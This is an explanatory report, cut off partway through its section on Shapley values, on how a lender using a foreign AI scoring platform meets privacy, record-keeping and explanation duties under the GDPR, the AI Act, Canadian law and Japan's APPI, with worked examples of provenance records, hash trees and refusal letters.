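PIPEDA has no list of approved countries. The lender remains accountable for the data whether the platform is in Canada or abroad. Under the Privacy Commissioner's 2009 guidelines, the lender should also tell applicants in clear language that a company in another country may process their information and that courts and police in that country may obtain it.

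Section 57 of Bill C-36 would require an organisation to carry out a privacy impact assessment before transferring personal information outside Canada, and to address the risks it finds through measures such as contract terms or an approved certification. The new commission could ask for a copy of the assessment. The bill leaves the details to regulations and does not explain whether one assessment can cover a continuing flow. One assessment per service is the sensible reading, since requiring a separate one for every loan application would be unreasonable.

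The law firm Blakes notes that this requirement would bring federal law closer to Quebec's. Quebec's rule is stricter in one respect, because it allows the transfer only if the assessment shows the information will receive adequate protection. The bill requires the lender to reduce the risks it identifies but sets no minimum standard for the result.

Article 28 of the APPI offers three routes for sending personal data to a company abroad:

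- The applicant consents, after the lender has named the country and described its privacy system and the recipient's safeguards.
- The recipient has a system of protection equivalent to what the APPI requires of Japanese businesses.
- The recipient is in a country the commission has approved, which so far means the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area.

The United States is not on the commission's list. Equivalent measures suit a scoring service better than consent, because the lender would need another way to score people who refuse consent. The lender can establish these measures through its contract with the platform, or rely on the platform's certification under the Asia-Pacific Cross-Border Privacy Rules. The lender must then check about once a year that the platform still follows the measures and that no American law interferes with them, and explain the arrangements to applicants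 who ask. Once the measures are in place, the lender can treat the platform as an entrusted party and does not need applicants' consent to send it their data.

### Does regional hosting solve the problem?

Many platforms let customers choose the region where their data is stored and processed. The lender could keep German applications in Frankfurt, Ontario applications in Toronto and Japanese applications in Tokyo. This removes the routine transfer to the United States, but data can still leave the region when someone elsewhere opens it.

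TikTok stored European users' data in the United States, Singapore and later Europe, and staff in China could access it remotely. Although the servers were outside China, the Irish data protection authority fined the company €530 million in May 2025, mostly because it had not shown that the data received protection essentially equivalent to the EU's when staff in China accessed it.

The lender could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its German applications stay in Frankfurt, but the platform's subsidiary in India handles support requests at night. An engineer there opens a failed request and reads an applicant's letter. Under the EDPB's guidelines, remote access by a separate company in another country is a transfer, so the platform also needs a legal mechanism for transfers to India, which its certification under the EU-US framework does not provide.

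The platform can limit such access by using only European support staff for this customer, or by giving engineers error reports without the applicant's data. If engineers sometimes need more access, the platform can require the lender's approval for each session and end the access after an hour. The lender should ask specifically about monitoring tools, which often send copies of requests to another company's servers in a different region.

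Under Japan's APPI, both the company and the server's location matter. If a foreign platform's engineers handle the data from abroad, the lender still has to consider Article 28, even if the data centre is in Tokyo. Under Canada's Bill C-36, using a server in Toronto would avoid the section 57 assessment only if the platform did not pass the information outside Canada for support or backup.

Ownership also matters because, under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that a company subject to US jurisdiction controls, even if the servers are abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. An American agency is unlikely to ask for a German's debt ratio, but the lender should record that judgement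 in its assessment and not describe the data as beyond the reach of American authorities.

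## Recording what the system did

An impact assessment describes how the scoring service should work. The lender also needs records of what the service did. All three privacy laws and the AI Act require some documentation, but none of them prescribes a full record of each loan decision.

### What the laws require companies to document

Article 30 of the GDPR requires the lender to keep a register of its processing activities. The entry for loan scoring must give the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it must also give the deletion periods and describe the security measures. The platform, as a processor, keeps a shorter register of the work it does for each customer. Both must show their registers to the regulator on request. The lender's single entry, perhaps a page long, would cover all 40,000 applications a month.

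An organisation with fewer than 250 employees does not need a register unless its processing is likely to pose a risk to people, is more than occasional or involves sensitive data. The EU is raising this limit through Omnibus IV, a simplification package separate from the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed a limit of 750 employees, according to the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*. Under the limits agreed in June 2026, a company must have fewer than 1,000 employees and either less than €200 million in turnover or less than €172 million in assets to qualify for the exemption, according to Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*.

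On 26 November, Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises de moins de 1 000 salariés* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had adopted the change. A company that wants to use the exemption should first check that the regulation has entered into force. The exemption would not help the lender, because credit scoring is high-risk processing and must stay in the register. In their joint opinion on the original proposal, the EDPB and EDPS (2025) called registers very useful for meeting other GDPR duties. For example, a lender that must tell an applicant who received her data can start from the register's list of recipients.

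PIPEDA does not require a register, but its Schedule 1 requires the lender to adopt privacy policies and procedures, document its purposes for collecting information, and keep information used in a decision long enough for the applicant to request access. Bill C-36, which is still before Parliament, would turn the policies into a formal privacy management program covering how the lender protects information, handles complaints, trains staff and explains its procedures. The new commission could ask to see the program. The lender would also have to record any new purpose before using information for it. The bill defines personal information to include inferences about a person, so a score of 0.58 would clearly count.

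Articles 29 and 30 of Japan's APPI require businesses to keep records of personal data they supply to or receive from third parties. If the lender passed a fraud flag to another lender with the applicant's consent, it would record the consent, the recipient, the applicant and the kind of data. The other lender would record who sent the flag and how the sender had obtained the information. Both would normally keep these records for three years.

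When the platform acts as an entrusted party, the lender does not need such a record for the applications it sends, provided it relies on equivalent measures for the transfer abroad. If it relies instead on applicants' consent to the foreign transfer, it needs one, even though the platform does the same work.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a log of individual decisions. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how it works. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) and the deployer to keep the logs they control. Each must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

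These duties start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. They do not cover the platform's fraud detector, because the Act's high-risk category for credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification but not for credit scoring, so the lender and the platform have to decide what to log.

### A record for each decision

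The platform needs to create a provenance record for every application, showing which data, model version and processing steps produced the output, because a one-page register entry is not enough to find out why the lender refused a particular applicant. The table shows the record for an applicant in Germany.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | LN-2026-11-04177 | Which loan file does this belong to? |
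| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | When did the platform score the application? |
| Inputs | Debt ratio 0.41; three missed payments; income €2,900; reference to the credit file | What did the model receive, and from where? |
| Model and rule versions | Repayment model 4.2; approval rule 7, threshold 0.60 | Which software produced the result? |
| Output | Score 0.58; refuse | What was the result? |
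| Explanation | The reasons in the applicant's letter, and the version of the tool that calculated them | Does the letter match the decision? |
| Human action | None | Did a person take part? |
| Legal ground | GDPR Article 6(1)(b), contract; Article 22(2)(a), necessary for a contract | Why could the lender use software for this? |
| Deletion date | 31 December 2029 | When must the record go? |

The platform can store the inputs as a snapshot, which is a copy of the values, or as a reference to data held elsewhere. A snapshot works well for a few numbers. A reference is better for a long letter or credit file, but it becomes useless if somebody later overwrites the file. The record should therefore also contain a hash, a 32-byte fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes a single character, the hash no longer matches.

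The snapshot must contain the values the model received, including wrong ones. Suppose the lookup step attached a previous tenant's three missed payments to the application. If staff later correct the record by overwriting that number with zero, the lender can no longer reproduce or explain the refusal. The lender should keep the original record and add the correction as a separate entry.

Version numbers matter because a platform may run two models at once. Akoush and colleagues describe a common way to release updates, in which the platform splits requests between the current model (the "champion") and a "challenger". If the challenger gets 5% of the applications, it scores 2,000 people a month. The lender would not be able to tell from the release date alone which model scored a given applicant.

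When an officer takes part, the word "reviewed" in the record is weak evidence of real human involvement. The record should show when the officer opened the application, which documents they opened, what they decided and why. These entries are also personal data about the officer, so the lender needs to limit who can see them.

To test the records, the lender can pick 100 at random and run the stored inputs through the stored model version. A credit model should return the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. A language model may write a different summary each time, so the record must contain the original summary, along with the prompt, model version and settings.

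*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes a broader record that includes design decisions and the later effects of an output. If the lender raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.65, the record would show who approved the change and on what evidence. It would also show whether a score was later added to a fraud list or a training set.

Singh and colleagues point out that organisations usually cannot track data once another organisation has them. They want each company to record when it shared data, with whom, on what basis and under what conditions. The lender and the platform can do this by using the same request identifier, which lets an investigator join their records. The paper introduces a concept, not a working system, but its advice is practical for a service that involves four organisations.

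### Mapping the data flow

A provenance record covers one application, while the dataflow graph maps the whole service. Akoush and colleagues describe two ways for a platform to obtain the graph. One is distributed tracing, which reconstructs the graph from a running system. Each component passes on the request identifier and reports its start and finish times and which component called it. A collector then joins these reports into the graph. Tracing suits platforms built from many small services, and Akoush and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of software teams use service-based designs.

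Engineers mostly use tracing to find slow or faulty components, so many systems keep only a sample. At a sampling rate of 1%, the platform would keep traces for 400 applications a month, and a refused applicant would have a 99% chance of having no trace. A trace shows that the scoring service called the credit lookup, but often not the values the lookup returned. The map omits any component that sends no reports and any copy of data that somebody later makes from a shared database.

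The other way is to build the pipeline as an explicit graph. Developers declare every component with its inputs and outputs, and the platform moves data along those connections, so the map exists before the first application arrives. Akoush and colleagues lean towards this approach, which some training pipelines already use. With a graph, engineers can inspect the data between any two steps and trace an odd score back to the input that caused it.

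Rebuilding an existing platform this way is expensive, and the declared graph can still be wrong if code inside a component sends data elsewhere. The safest approach is to have both the declared graph and the traces, and compare them. If the traces include a monitoring company that is missing from the graph, the lender has found an undeclared recipient and probably a mistake in its Article 30 register.

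Tang and Østvold (2022), in *Assessing Software Privacy using the Privacy Flow-Graph*, present a tool that analyses a program's source code, without running it, to map where personal data enter, which operations use them and where they leave. They applied it to the messaging service Signal and to the client software of Nextcloud, a file storage service, then used the graphs to answer questions from an impact assessment. This method can find a path that data take only once a year, which a month of traces would probably miss, but it cannot show which path a particular application took.

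All these methods assume that the lender knows which models it uses. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers often add language models to products without telling compliance staff. It proposes a framework that searches the traces companies already collect to monitor performance. These traces can show which model ran, which pipeline called it and whether software removed personal details from the log. The framework adds any undocumented system it finds to the company's inventory.

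Bandara and colleagues designed the search to read technical settings rather than the text of prompts, so it should not create another copy of applicants' letters. It can only find systems that send traces, so it will miss an officer pasting a letter into a personal chatbot account.

### Compliance by construction

Good records help the lender find a breach after it happens. In *Position: GDPR Compliance by Construction* (2019), Schwarzkopf and colleagues argued for databases that prevent some breaches by design. Each person's data would be stored in a separate small database. The system would build shared tables from these databases and track which entries depend on each person's data. If the lender removed one applicant's database, the system would automatically remove that applicant's data from every table that used it.

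The 2019 paper set out a design, and Schwarzkopf and other researchers later built systems based on similar ideas. One is K9db (2023), a database in which developers mark who owns each kind of data. It uses this information to determine how to retrieve or delete one person's data, and warns developers if their design risks breaking the GDPR. In tests, it was at least as fast as existing storage systems but used somewhat more space.

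Sesame (2024) attaches a policy to each piece of data and checks it before the data leave the program. A platform could use such a policy to keep applicants' letters out of its training data. Sesame's automatic guarantees covered 95% of the code in four web applications, and developers had to review the rest by hand. It slowed the applications by 3–10%, or by 10–55% when it had to run code in isolation. Neither system can delete an applicant's influence from a trained model, because the model's internal numbers do not belong to identifiable people as database rows do.

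Adding strict logging to existing software can slow it down much more. In *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems*, Shah and colleagues (2019) modified the database Redis to log every request before moving on. Redis then handled about one-twentieth as many requests. The lender would hardly notice such a slowdown, because it receives an application every 65 seconds on average. A platform with thousands of requests a second may have to save its records in batches, and would lose the latest batch if a server failed.

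### Committing to a month of records

At about 4 KB each, 40,000 provenance records take up 160 MB a month, or just under 2 GB a year, so storing them is cheap. It is harder to stop anyone from changing a record once an applicant complains.

A hash tree makes such changes detectable. The platform hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 40,000 hashes into 20,000. It repeats this step until one hash, the root, is left. That takes 16 rounds, because 15 rounds can cover only 32,768 records. If the platform publishes the root, it commits itself to the whole month's records, because changing any of them would produce a different root.

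Suppose the refused applicant's case reaches a regulator. The platform supplies her record and the hash that joined it in each round, a total of 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes. The regulator hashes the record, joins the result to the first of the 16 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the remaining hashes in order. If the final result matches the published root, the record belongs to that month and nobody has changed it since the root was published. The regulator can check this without seeing any other applicant's data.

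The platform can change records until it publishes the root. Publishing the root daily instead of monthly shortens that period to a day. With about 1,330 applications a day, a proof needs only 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. Somebody else must also keep a copy of the root, because a platform with the only copy could replace it along with the records.

A hash tree does not show that the platform recorded every application, but the lender can check this by comparing the number of records with the number of applications it sent. The tree also does not show that a record was true when the platform wrote it. Showing that takes other techniques, such as a signed statement from the hardware about the software it was running.

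### Keeping evidence and deleting data

The GDPR requires the lender to demonstrate compliance, but Article 5(1)(e) prohibits it from keeping identifiable data for longer than its purposes require. Section 52 of Bill C-36 would likewise require the lender to dispose of information it no longer needs, while section 53 would require it to keep information used in a decision long enough for the person to request access. Neither the GDPR nor the bill sets a number of years for keeping records of a refused loan.

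The lender can base the retention period on the claims it may face. Under German civil law, the ordinary limitation period is three years, running from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it. An applicant refused on 3 November 2026 could therefore bring a claim until the end of 2029, which explains the deletion date in the example. The possibility of a claim justifies keeping the provenance record, but not every gateway log and monitoring copy. If the applicant sues, the lender should suspend deletion of her record and delete other applicants' records on schedule.

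The AI Act affects the 30-day limit the lender chose in its impact assessment. From December 2027, six months of logs would cover 240,000 coded applications, six times the number the lender assumed a leak at the platform could expose. The lender could have the platform write these logs directly to storage that only the lender controls. Otherwise, the lender has to update the assessment.

Separate storage also limits the damage from a leak. The lender can keep the list that links application numbers to names in one system and the provenance records in another, with different staff in charge of each. It can also encrypt each record with a separate key. Deleting a record's key then makes every copy of it unreadable, including those in old backups.

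The platform can delete a record but keep its hash in the hash tree, so the proofs for the other 39,999 records will still work. But a hash of predictable data is easy to reverse. Suppose an attacker knows everything in a deleted record except the three inputs. If there are 100 possible debt ratios, 13 possible counts of missed payments and 100 income bands, the attacker can try all 130,000 combinations on a laptop within seconds and find the one that produces the hash.

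To prevent this, the platform adds a salt, a long random number different for each record, before it calculates the hash. It keeps the salt secret and deletes it with the record, so nobody can test guesses afterwards. In 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority accepted that a similar method comes close to erasure, though it is not strictly erasure. The lender should treat the hash as personal data for as long as the salt exists.

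A lender that uses a zero-retention service must save the letter, the prompt, the summary the officer read, the model version and the settings at the time. If an applicant later complains that the summary left out her hospital stay, the platform will no longer have the prompt or the answer. The lender should also ask for a fixed model version, because a name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next week.

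Even if the platform keeps none of the text, it can return a signed receipt containing the time, the model version and salted hashes of the prompt and the answer. The lender keeps the receipt and the salts with its own copies of the text, and can later show that those copies match what the platform processed.

### Signs that the records are wrong

Suppose an engineer replaces the repayment model and forgets to change the version number. The records look complete because they all still list version 4.2. The lender can catch this by scoring the same 20 invented applications every morning. If one application's score rises from 0.58 to 0.61 under the same version number, something changed without a log entry, and a real applicant with the same data would have been refused yesterday but approved today.

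Other failures leave different signs.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The platform did not record some decisions | The lender sent 40,000 applications, but the platform has 39,720 records |
| The platform scored an application twice after a timeout | Two records have the same request identifier, perhaps with different scores |
| Somebody overwrote a credit file | The file's hash differs from the one in the record |
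| A tool explained the wrong model | The explanation and the score name different model versions |
| An officer approved refusals without reading them | Decisions follow within seconds, always with the same reason |
| A component sends data to an undeclared recipient | The traces include a company that is missing from the declared graph |
| The platform missed a deletion | A search of live systems and backups finds records past their deletion date |

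The 280 missing records in the first row are only 0.7% of the month's total, but they may all come from the same period. At one application every 65 seconds, a five-hour logging failure would account for all of them if the platform kept scoring. The lender should decide in advance whether scoring stops when logging fails. For loans, stopping is usually better, because an applicant can wait five hours for an answer, but the lender may never be able to explain a refusal it did not record.

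## What an explanation must legally contain

A good record shows the lender why its software refused an applicant, but the law determines how much of that record the applicant can see. The lender may have three duties: to publish a general notice about its scoring, to answer applicants who ask what data it holds, and to give the reasons for a particular refusal. The GDPR requires all three when software makes the decision. PIPEDA and the APPI require notice and access, but neither expressly requires the lender to give reasons.

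### Notice and access under the GDPR

Under Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g), the lender must tell applicants that software will make the decision, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data the lender collects from the applicant, such as her income, and requires notice at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as the missed payments in a credit file, and allows up to a month. One notice on the application form, identical for all 40,000 monthly applicants, can satisfy both articles. It might explain that software predicts repayment from debts, income and missed payments, and automatically refuses applications that score too low.

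Article 15(1)(h) lets an applicant request this information later. The lender has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge. It must also give her a copy of her data and tell her where it came from and who received it.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 describe the information in the same words, so lawyers disagreed about whether a refused applicant could learn more than the notice already contained. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals only guide interpretation, and Article 22(3) leaves this right out of its list of safeguards. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. A notice given before the decision can only describe how the system works in general, and they thought the same words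 in Article 15 required no more than that.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. An applicant cannot effectively contest a refusal if she does not know it depended on three missed payments, which may belong to a previous tenant at her address.

### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of this dispute. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic. The bureau had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but it refused to say more, claiming that the rest was a trade secret.

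An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the bureau had to disclose to her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the bureau's answer. The court had reason to suspect that the bureau's account was false, because the information it sent CK showed that her credit was very good.

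The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the company used and how. The judges reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that she could not otherwise contest the decision effectively.

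Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the lender sent a refused applicant the weights in its repayment model, the answer would be accurate but useless to most people. The court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with two missed payments instead of three, we would have approved your application".

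The court did not say that a counterfactual is always enough. It also required the bureau to explain any difference between the favourable result it reported to CK and the one that led to the refusal. A lender that clearly explained a model it had not used would therefore still break the rule.

CK could use her copy of the data to check whether the data were correct, but not whether the explanation was true. An applicant usually needs a regulator or a court to check the explanation.

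The judgment concerns decisions made by software alone. If a loan officer actually makes the decision, the applicant can still get her data, including the score, but her right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) is less certain. The article requires information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions, which leaves it unclear whether other decisions are covered.

Explaining a refusal does not make it lawful, because the lender also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the credit bureau KSV1870 could not show that any exception covered its scoring. The Austrian authority accepted, however, that the electricity supplier Unsere Wasserkraft needed automation for its contracts. The supplier receives 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month and would have needed about 18 full-time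 employees to spend 30 minutes on each. That decision supports the lender's own argument that its volume of applications makes automation necessary.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who wants to know why software rejected her is using the right as intended, but a company might accuse someone preparing a lawsuit of abusing it.

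### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet could not keep its method secret just by calling it a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the year of scores the expert wanted. Austrian law conflicted with the GDPR, the court found, because it excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret, instead of requiring the interests to be weighed case by case.

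Suppose the lender gives an applicant her data, her score and a counterfactual, but withholds the model's exact weights. If she complains, the lender must show the weights to the authority, whose staff have a duty of secrecy.

The judgment leaves unclear whether the lender must go to the authority every time it withholds something, or only after a complaint. Under the first reading, if 1% of the 12,000 refused applicants asked for the weights each month, a single lender would send the authority 120 files a month. Waiting for a complaint is more practical, but the lender should tell applicants what it has withheld and where they can complain.

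The secret may belong to the developer that licensed the model to the platform. The lender must still answer the applicant, so its contracts should entitle it to the information it needs to explain the decision and allow it to show the rest to a regulator or court.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

In 2025, the Hamburg data protection commissioner's office fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately meeting its duties to inform customers who asked why their credit card applications had been refused (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). Software had refused several customers' applications even though they had good credit. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and made substantial efforts to improve its process, and the company accepted the penalty.

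Berlin's regulator had taken a similar view before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, when it fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 over another refused credit card. The GDPR fines database Enforcement Tracker lists the bank as *Deutsche Kreditbank*. According to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine for violating GDPR*, the customer had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score, but the bank gave him only general information about its scoring method. The fine was more than half of the €549,410 that the regulator reported imposing on private organisations in 2023 (BlnBDI, 2024).

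Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025) compares the Hamburg case with a €2.7 million fine on the Dutch arm of the credit bureau Experian. The comparison is loose, because the Dutch authority objected both that Experian collected data without sufficient justification and that it failed to inform people properly. In the two German cases, the regulators penalised poor answers to individual customers, so a lender with an excellent privacy notice can still receive such a fine.

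### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes using the system's output, so it could help a loan applicant whose loan officer relied on a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

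It is uncertain when the right in Article 86 starts. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is not in the high-risk chapter that lawmakers postponed. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in that chapter and apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Applicants probably cannot rely on the right yet. The lender can easily prepare for it by recording how each officer used the score.

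### Access to credit scores in Canada

PIPEDA's Principle 4.8, as quoted in Proteus-Cyber's *Principle 8*, requires organisations to make information about their privacy practices readily available "in a form that is generally understandable". This includes a general account of how they use personal information, so the lender should mention its scoring. Principle 4.9 entitles applicants to see the information the lender holds about them and to be told how the lender has used and disclosed it.

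The applicant must ask in writing, and the lender must reply within 30 days. The lender can take up to 30 more days if it needs to consult others or if meeting the deadline would unreasonably interfere with its work, but it must tell her about the extension within the first 30. Failing to reply counts as a refusal. Under the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Interpretation Bulletin*, a partial answer does not meet the deadline, and an organization generally still controls information held by its service provider. The lender must therefore retrieve the platform's records in time.

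The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Bank fails to respond to access request within time limit* (2003) concerns a man who asked a bank for his information and the precise reasons it had refused him a credit card. The bank took more than fifteen weeks to answer, eventually sending him the credit report and explaining that he had repeatedly paid another account late. The finding treated the delay as a refusal of access but did not establish a separate duty to give reasons.

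A credit score is personal information in Canada, but a bank may be able to withhold it. *Privacy Commissioner releases finding on a bank's refusal to release credit score* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2002) describes a bank's argument that its internal score was a corporate opinion. The commissioner, George Radwanski, rejected that argument but accepted that releasing scores could reveal the bank's scoring model. PIPEDA allows organisations to withhold personal information if access would reveal confidential commercial information, but they must release any personal information they can separate from the confidential material.

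A study the bank had commissioned concluded that somebody could reconstruct its model from as few as 24 scores. The commissioner's own expert thought an exact reconstruction highly unlikely but agreed that the scores would make it easier to approximate the model. Radwanski doubted that fraudsters or rival banks would go to such trouble, but gave the bank the benefit of the doubt. *Bank refuses customer access to internal credit score* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2002) extended this approach to financial institutions' internal scoring models in general.

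The bank's argument would be stronger for a simple model. Suppose the model multiplies each of three inputs by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total to a score with a known formula. An attacker who knew the inputs could work out the three weights and the constant from four exact scores. Giving applicants only the main reasons would reveal much less.

Regulators have since become stricter about this exception. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Financial institution originally misuses confidential commercial information exemption to withhold personal information* (2017) cites the Federal Court's ruling in *Bertucci v. Royal Bank of Canada* that the standard for withholding information is "very high". That case and the 2017 finding did not concern credit scores, so they do not overturn the 2002 findings. The lender can probably still withhold the exact score of 0.58,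 but it needs evidence that disclosure would reveal the model.

Radwanski added that the customer remained entitled to "a full and satisfactory explanation in understandable terms" of any decision the bank made about her. His statement is the best Canadian authority for a duty to give reasons, but it is weak because the commissioner's findings do not bind the courts and PIPEDA does not expressly impose one. In *Bertucci*, the court ordered the bank to release personal information but did not hold that it owed its former customers reasons for closing their accounts, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Orders Bank to Provide Ex-Customers with Undisclosed Personal Information* points out. The lender should still give its main reasons, especially if it withholds the score.

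### The right to an explanation in Bill C-36

Bill C-36 would put this duty into statute. Section 62 covers the general public notice, and section 63 covers the explanation an applicant can request. According to the House of Commons of Canada text, that explanation would have to include the type of personal information used, its source and the "reasons or principal factors" behind the result.

For the refused applicant, the type of information would be her payment history, the source would be the credit bureau, and the principal factors might be her missed payments and debt ratio. The bill does not require the explanation to include the actual figures, but she could obtain them through her separate right of access. The deadline would remain 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more.

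The bill keeps the exception for confidential commercial information but words it as a limit on access to personal information. Read literally, the exception would let the lender withhold a score but not the explanation. A lender might reply that Parliament cannot have meant to protect a model when someone requests a score but expose it when they request an explanation. Since the bill requires an explanation to give the principal factors but not their weights, the lender could usually explain a refusal without revealing the model.

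### Disclosure in Japan

Article 32 of the APPI requires the lender to make available to applicants the purposes for which it uses the data it holds. Under Article 33, an applicant can ask for her own data, and the lender must disclose them without delay. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but she can sue if two weeks pass without an answer.

The commission's guidelines treat judgements and evaluations of a person as personal information, so a credit score qualifies. But Article 33 lets a business withhold data if disclosure could seriously interfere with its operations. One example in the financial-sector guidelines is information that a lender has added during a credit assessment. A Japanese applicant may therefore receive the lender's records of her income and missed payments but not her score.

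The APPI does not require the lender to explain why it refused the loan. Under Article 36, a business should try to explain why it has turned down a request for disclosure. The lender might therefore explain why the score is confidential without saying why it was too low.

Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first published in 2024, go further but are not binding. They recommend that companies tell the people concerned that they use AI, how they use it and what its limits are, and that they make results easier to explain. They do not call for companies to disclose algorithms or source code. Some Japanese companies already give reasons. Since November 2024, the credit bureau CIC has let people see their score, which ranges from 200 to 800, with up to four reasons for it.

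### Three replies to the same applicant

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who scored 0.58, and she asks in writing for her data and the reasons. The table shows the main parts of the reply she would get if she lived in Germany, Ontario or Japan. The Ontario and Japanese replies assume that the lender can justify withholding the score.

| | Germany: GDPR | Ontario: PIPEDA | Japan: APPI |
|---|---|---|---|
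| Deadline | One month | 30 days | Without delay |
| Data | "We used your debt ratio (0.41), three missed payments and the income you stated. We enclose a copy of your data." | The same | The same |
| Source | "The missed payments come from your credit bureau file." | Encouraged but not required | Not required |
| Use | "Software refused your application. A platform in the United States calculated the score for us." | "We used these data to calculate a score and decide on your application." | "We use these data to calculate a credit score and decide on applications." |
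| Score | "You scored 0.58. We refuse applications that score under 0.60." | "We are withholding your score because it would reveal our confidential scoring model." | "We are withholding your score because disclosing it would seriously interfere with our credit assessments." |
| Reasons | "Your missed payments and debt ratio lowered your score most. With two missed payments instead of three, we would have approved your application." | "The main reasons were your missed payments and debt ratio." The commissioner expects this, but PIPEDA does not expressly require it. | Not required |

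All three replies let the applicant notice that the missed payments belong to somebody else. Only the German reply explains that one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision, so in Japan she might not realise that the mistake mattered.

The lender could send the German version to everyone, since neither PIPEDA nor the APPI prevents it from explaining more than it must. The lender would reveal slightly more about its model, but would need only one process for producing explanations and would already meet most of what Bill C-36 would require.

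## Producing an explanation that is true of the model

A refusal letter can meet every formal requirement and still give the wrong reason. A scoring model returns only a number, so the platform needs other software to work out which inputs lowered the score. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the explanation must describe the procedure the lender actually applied.

Akoush and colleagues want platforms to reveal an output's assumptions, its main inputs and the smallest change that would alter the output. The lender has to work out the assumptions from the provenance record and the dataflow graph, because no formula finds them. Two of these assumptions are that the credit file belongs to the applicant and that the model suits borrowers like her.

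Software can help with part of this search. Akoush and colleagues mention recursive attribution, which links an odd result to its most likely cause, then finds the cause of that, and so on until it reaches the user's input. It might trace a low score to four missed payments, then to the credit lookup, and finally to an address the applicant once shared with somebody else's file.

The usual way to rank the inputs is to calculate Shapley values. To find the smallest change, the platform searches for a counterfactual.

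### Shapley values for one refusal

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute in different combinations. Explanation software applies his method by treating a model's inputs as the players and its score as the winnings.

Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 0.48, four missed payments and an income of €2,700. She scores 0.46, and the lender refuses her. The platform compares her with a typical approved applicant, who has a debt ratio of 0.30, no missed payments and an income of €3,000. It runs the model on every combination of values from the two applications.

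| Inputs set to the applicant's own values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Debt ratio | 0.66 |
| Missed payments | 0.64 |
| Income | 0.74 |
| Debt ratio and missed payments | 0.48 |
| Debt ratio and income | 0.64 |
| Missed payments and income | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.46 |

The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the score when the platform switches that input from the typical value to the applicant's, taken over every order in which it could switch the inputs:

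φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs that leaves out input i. The score v(S) is what the model returns when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have typical values. The sum covers every possible S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

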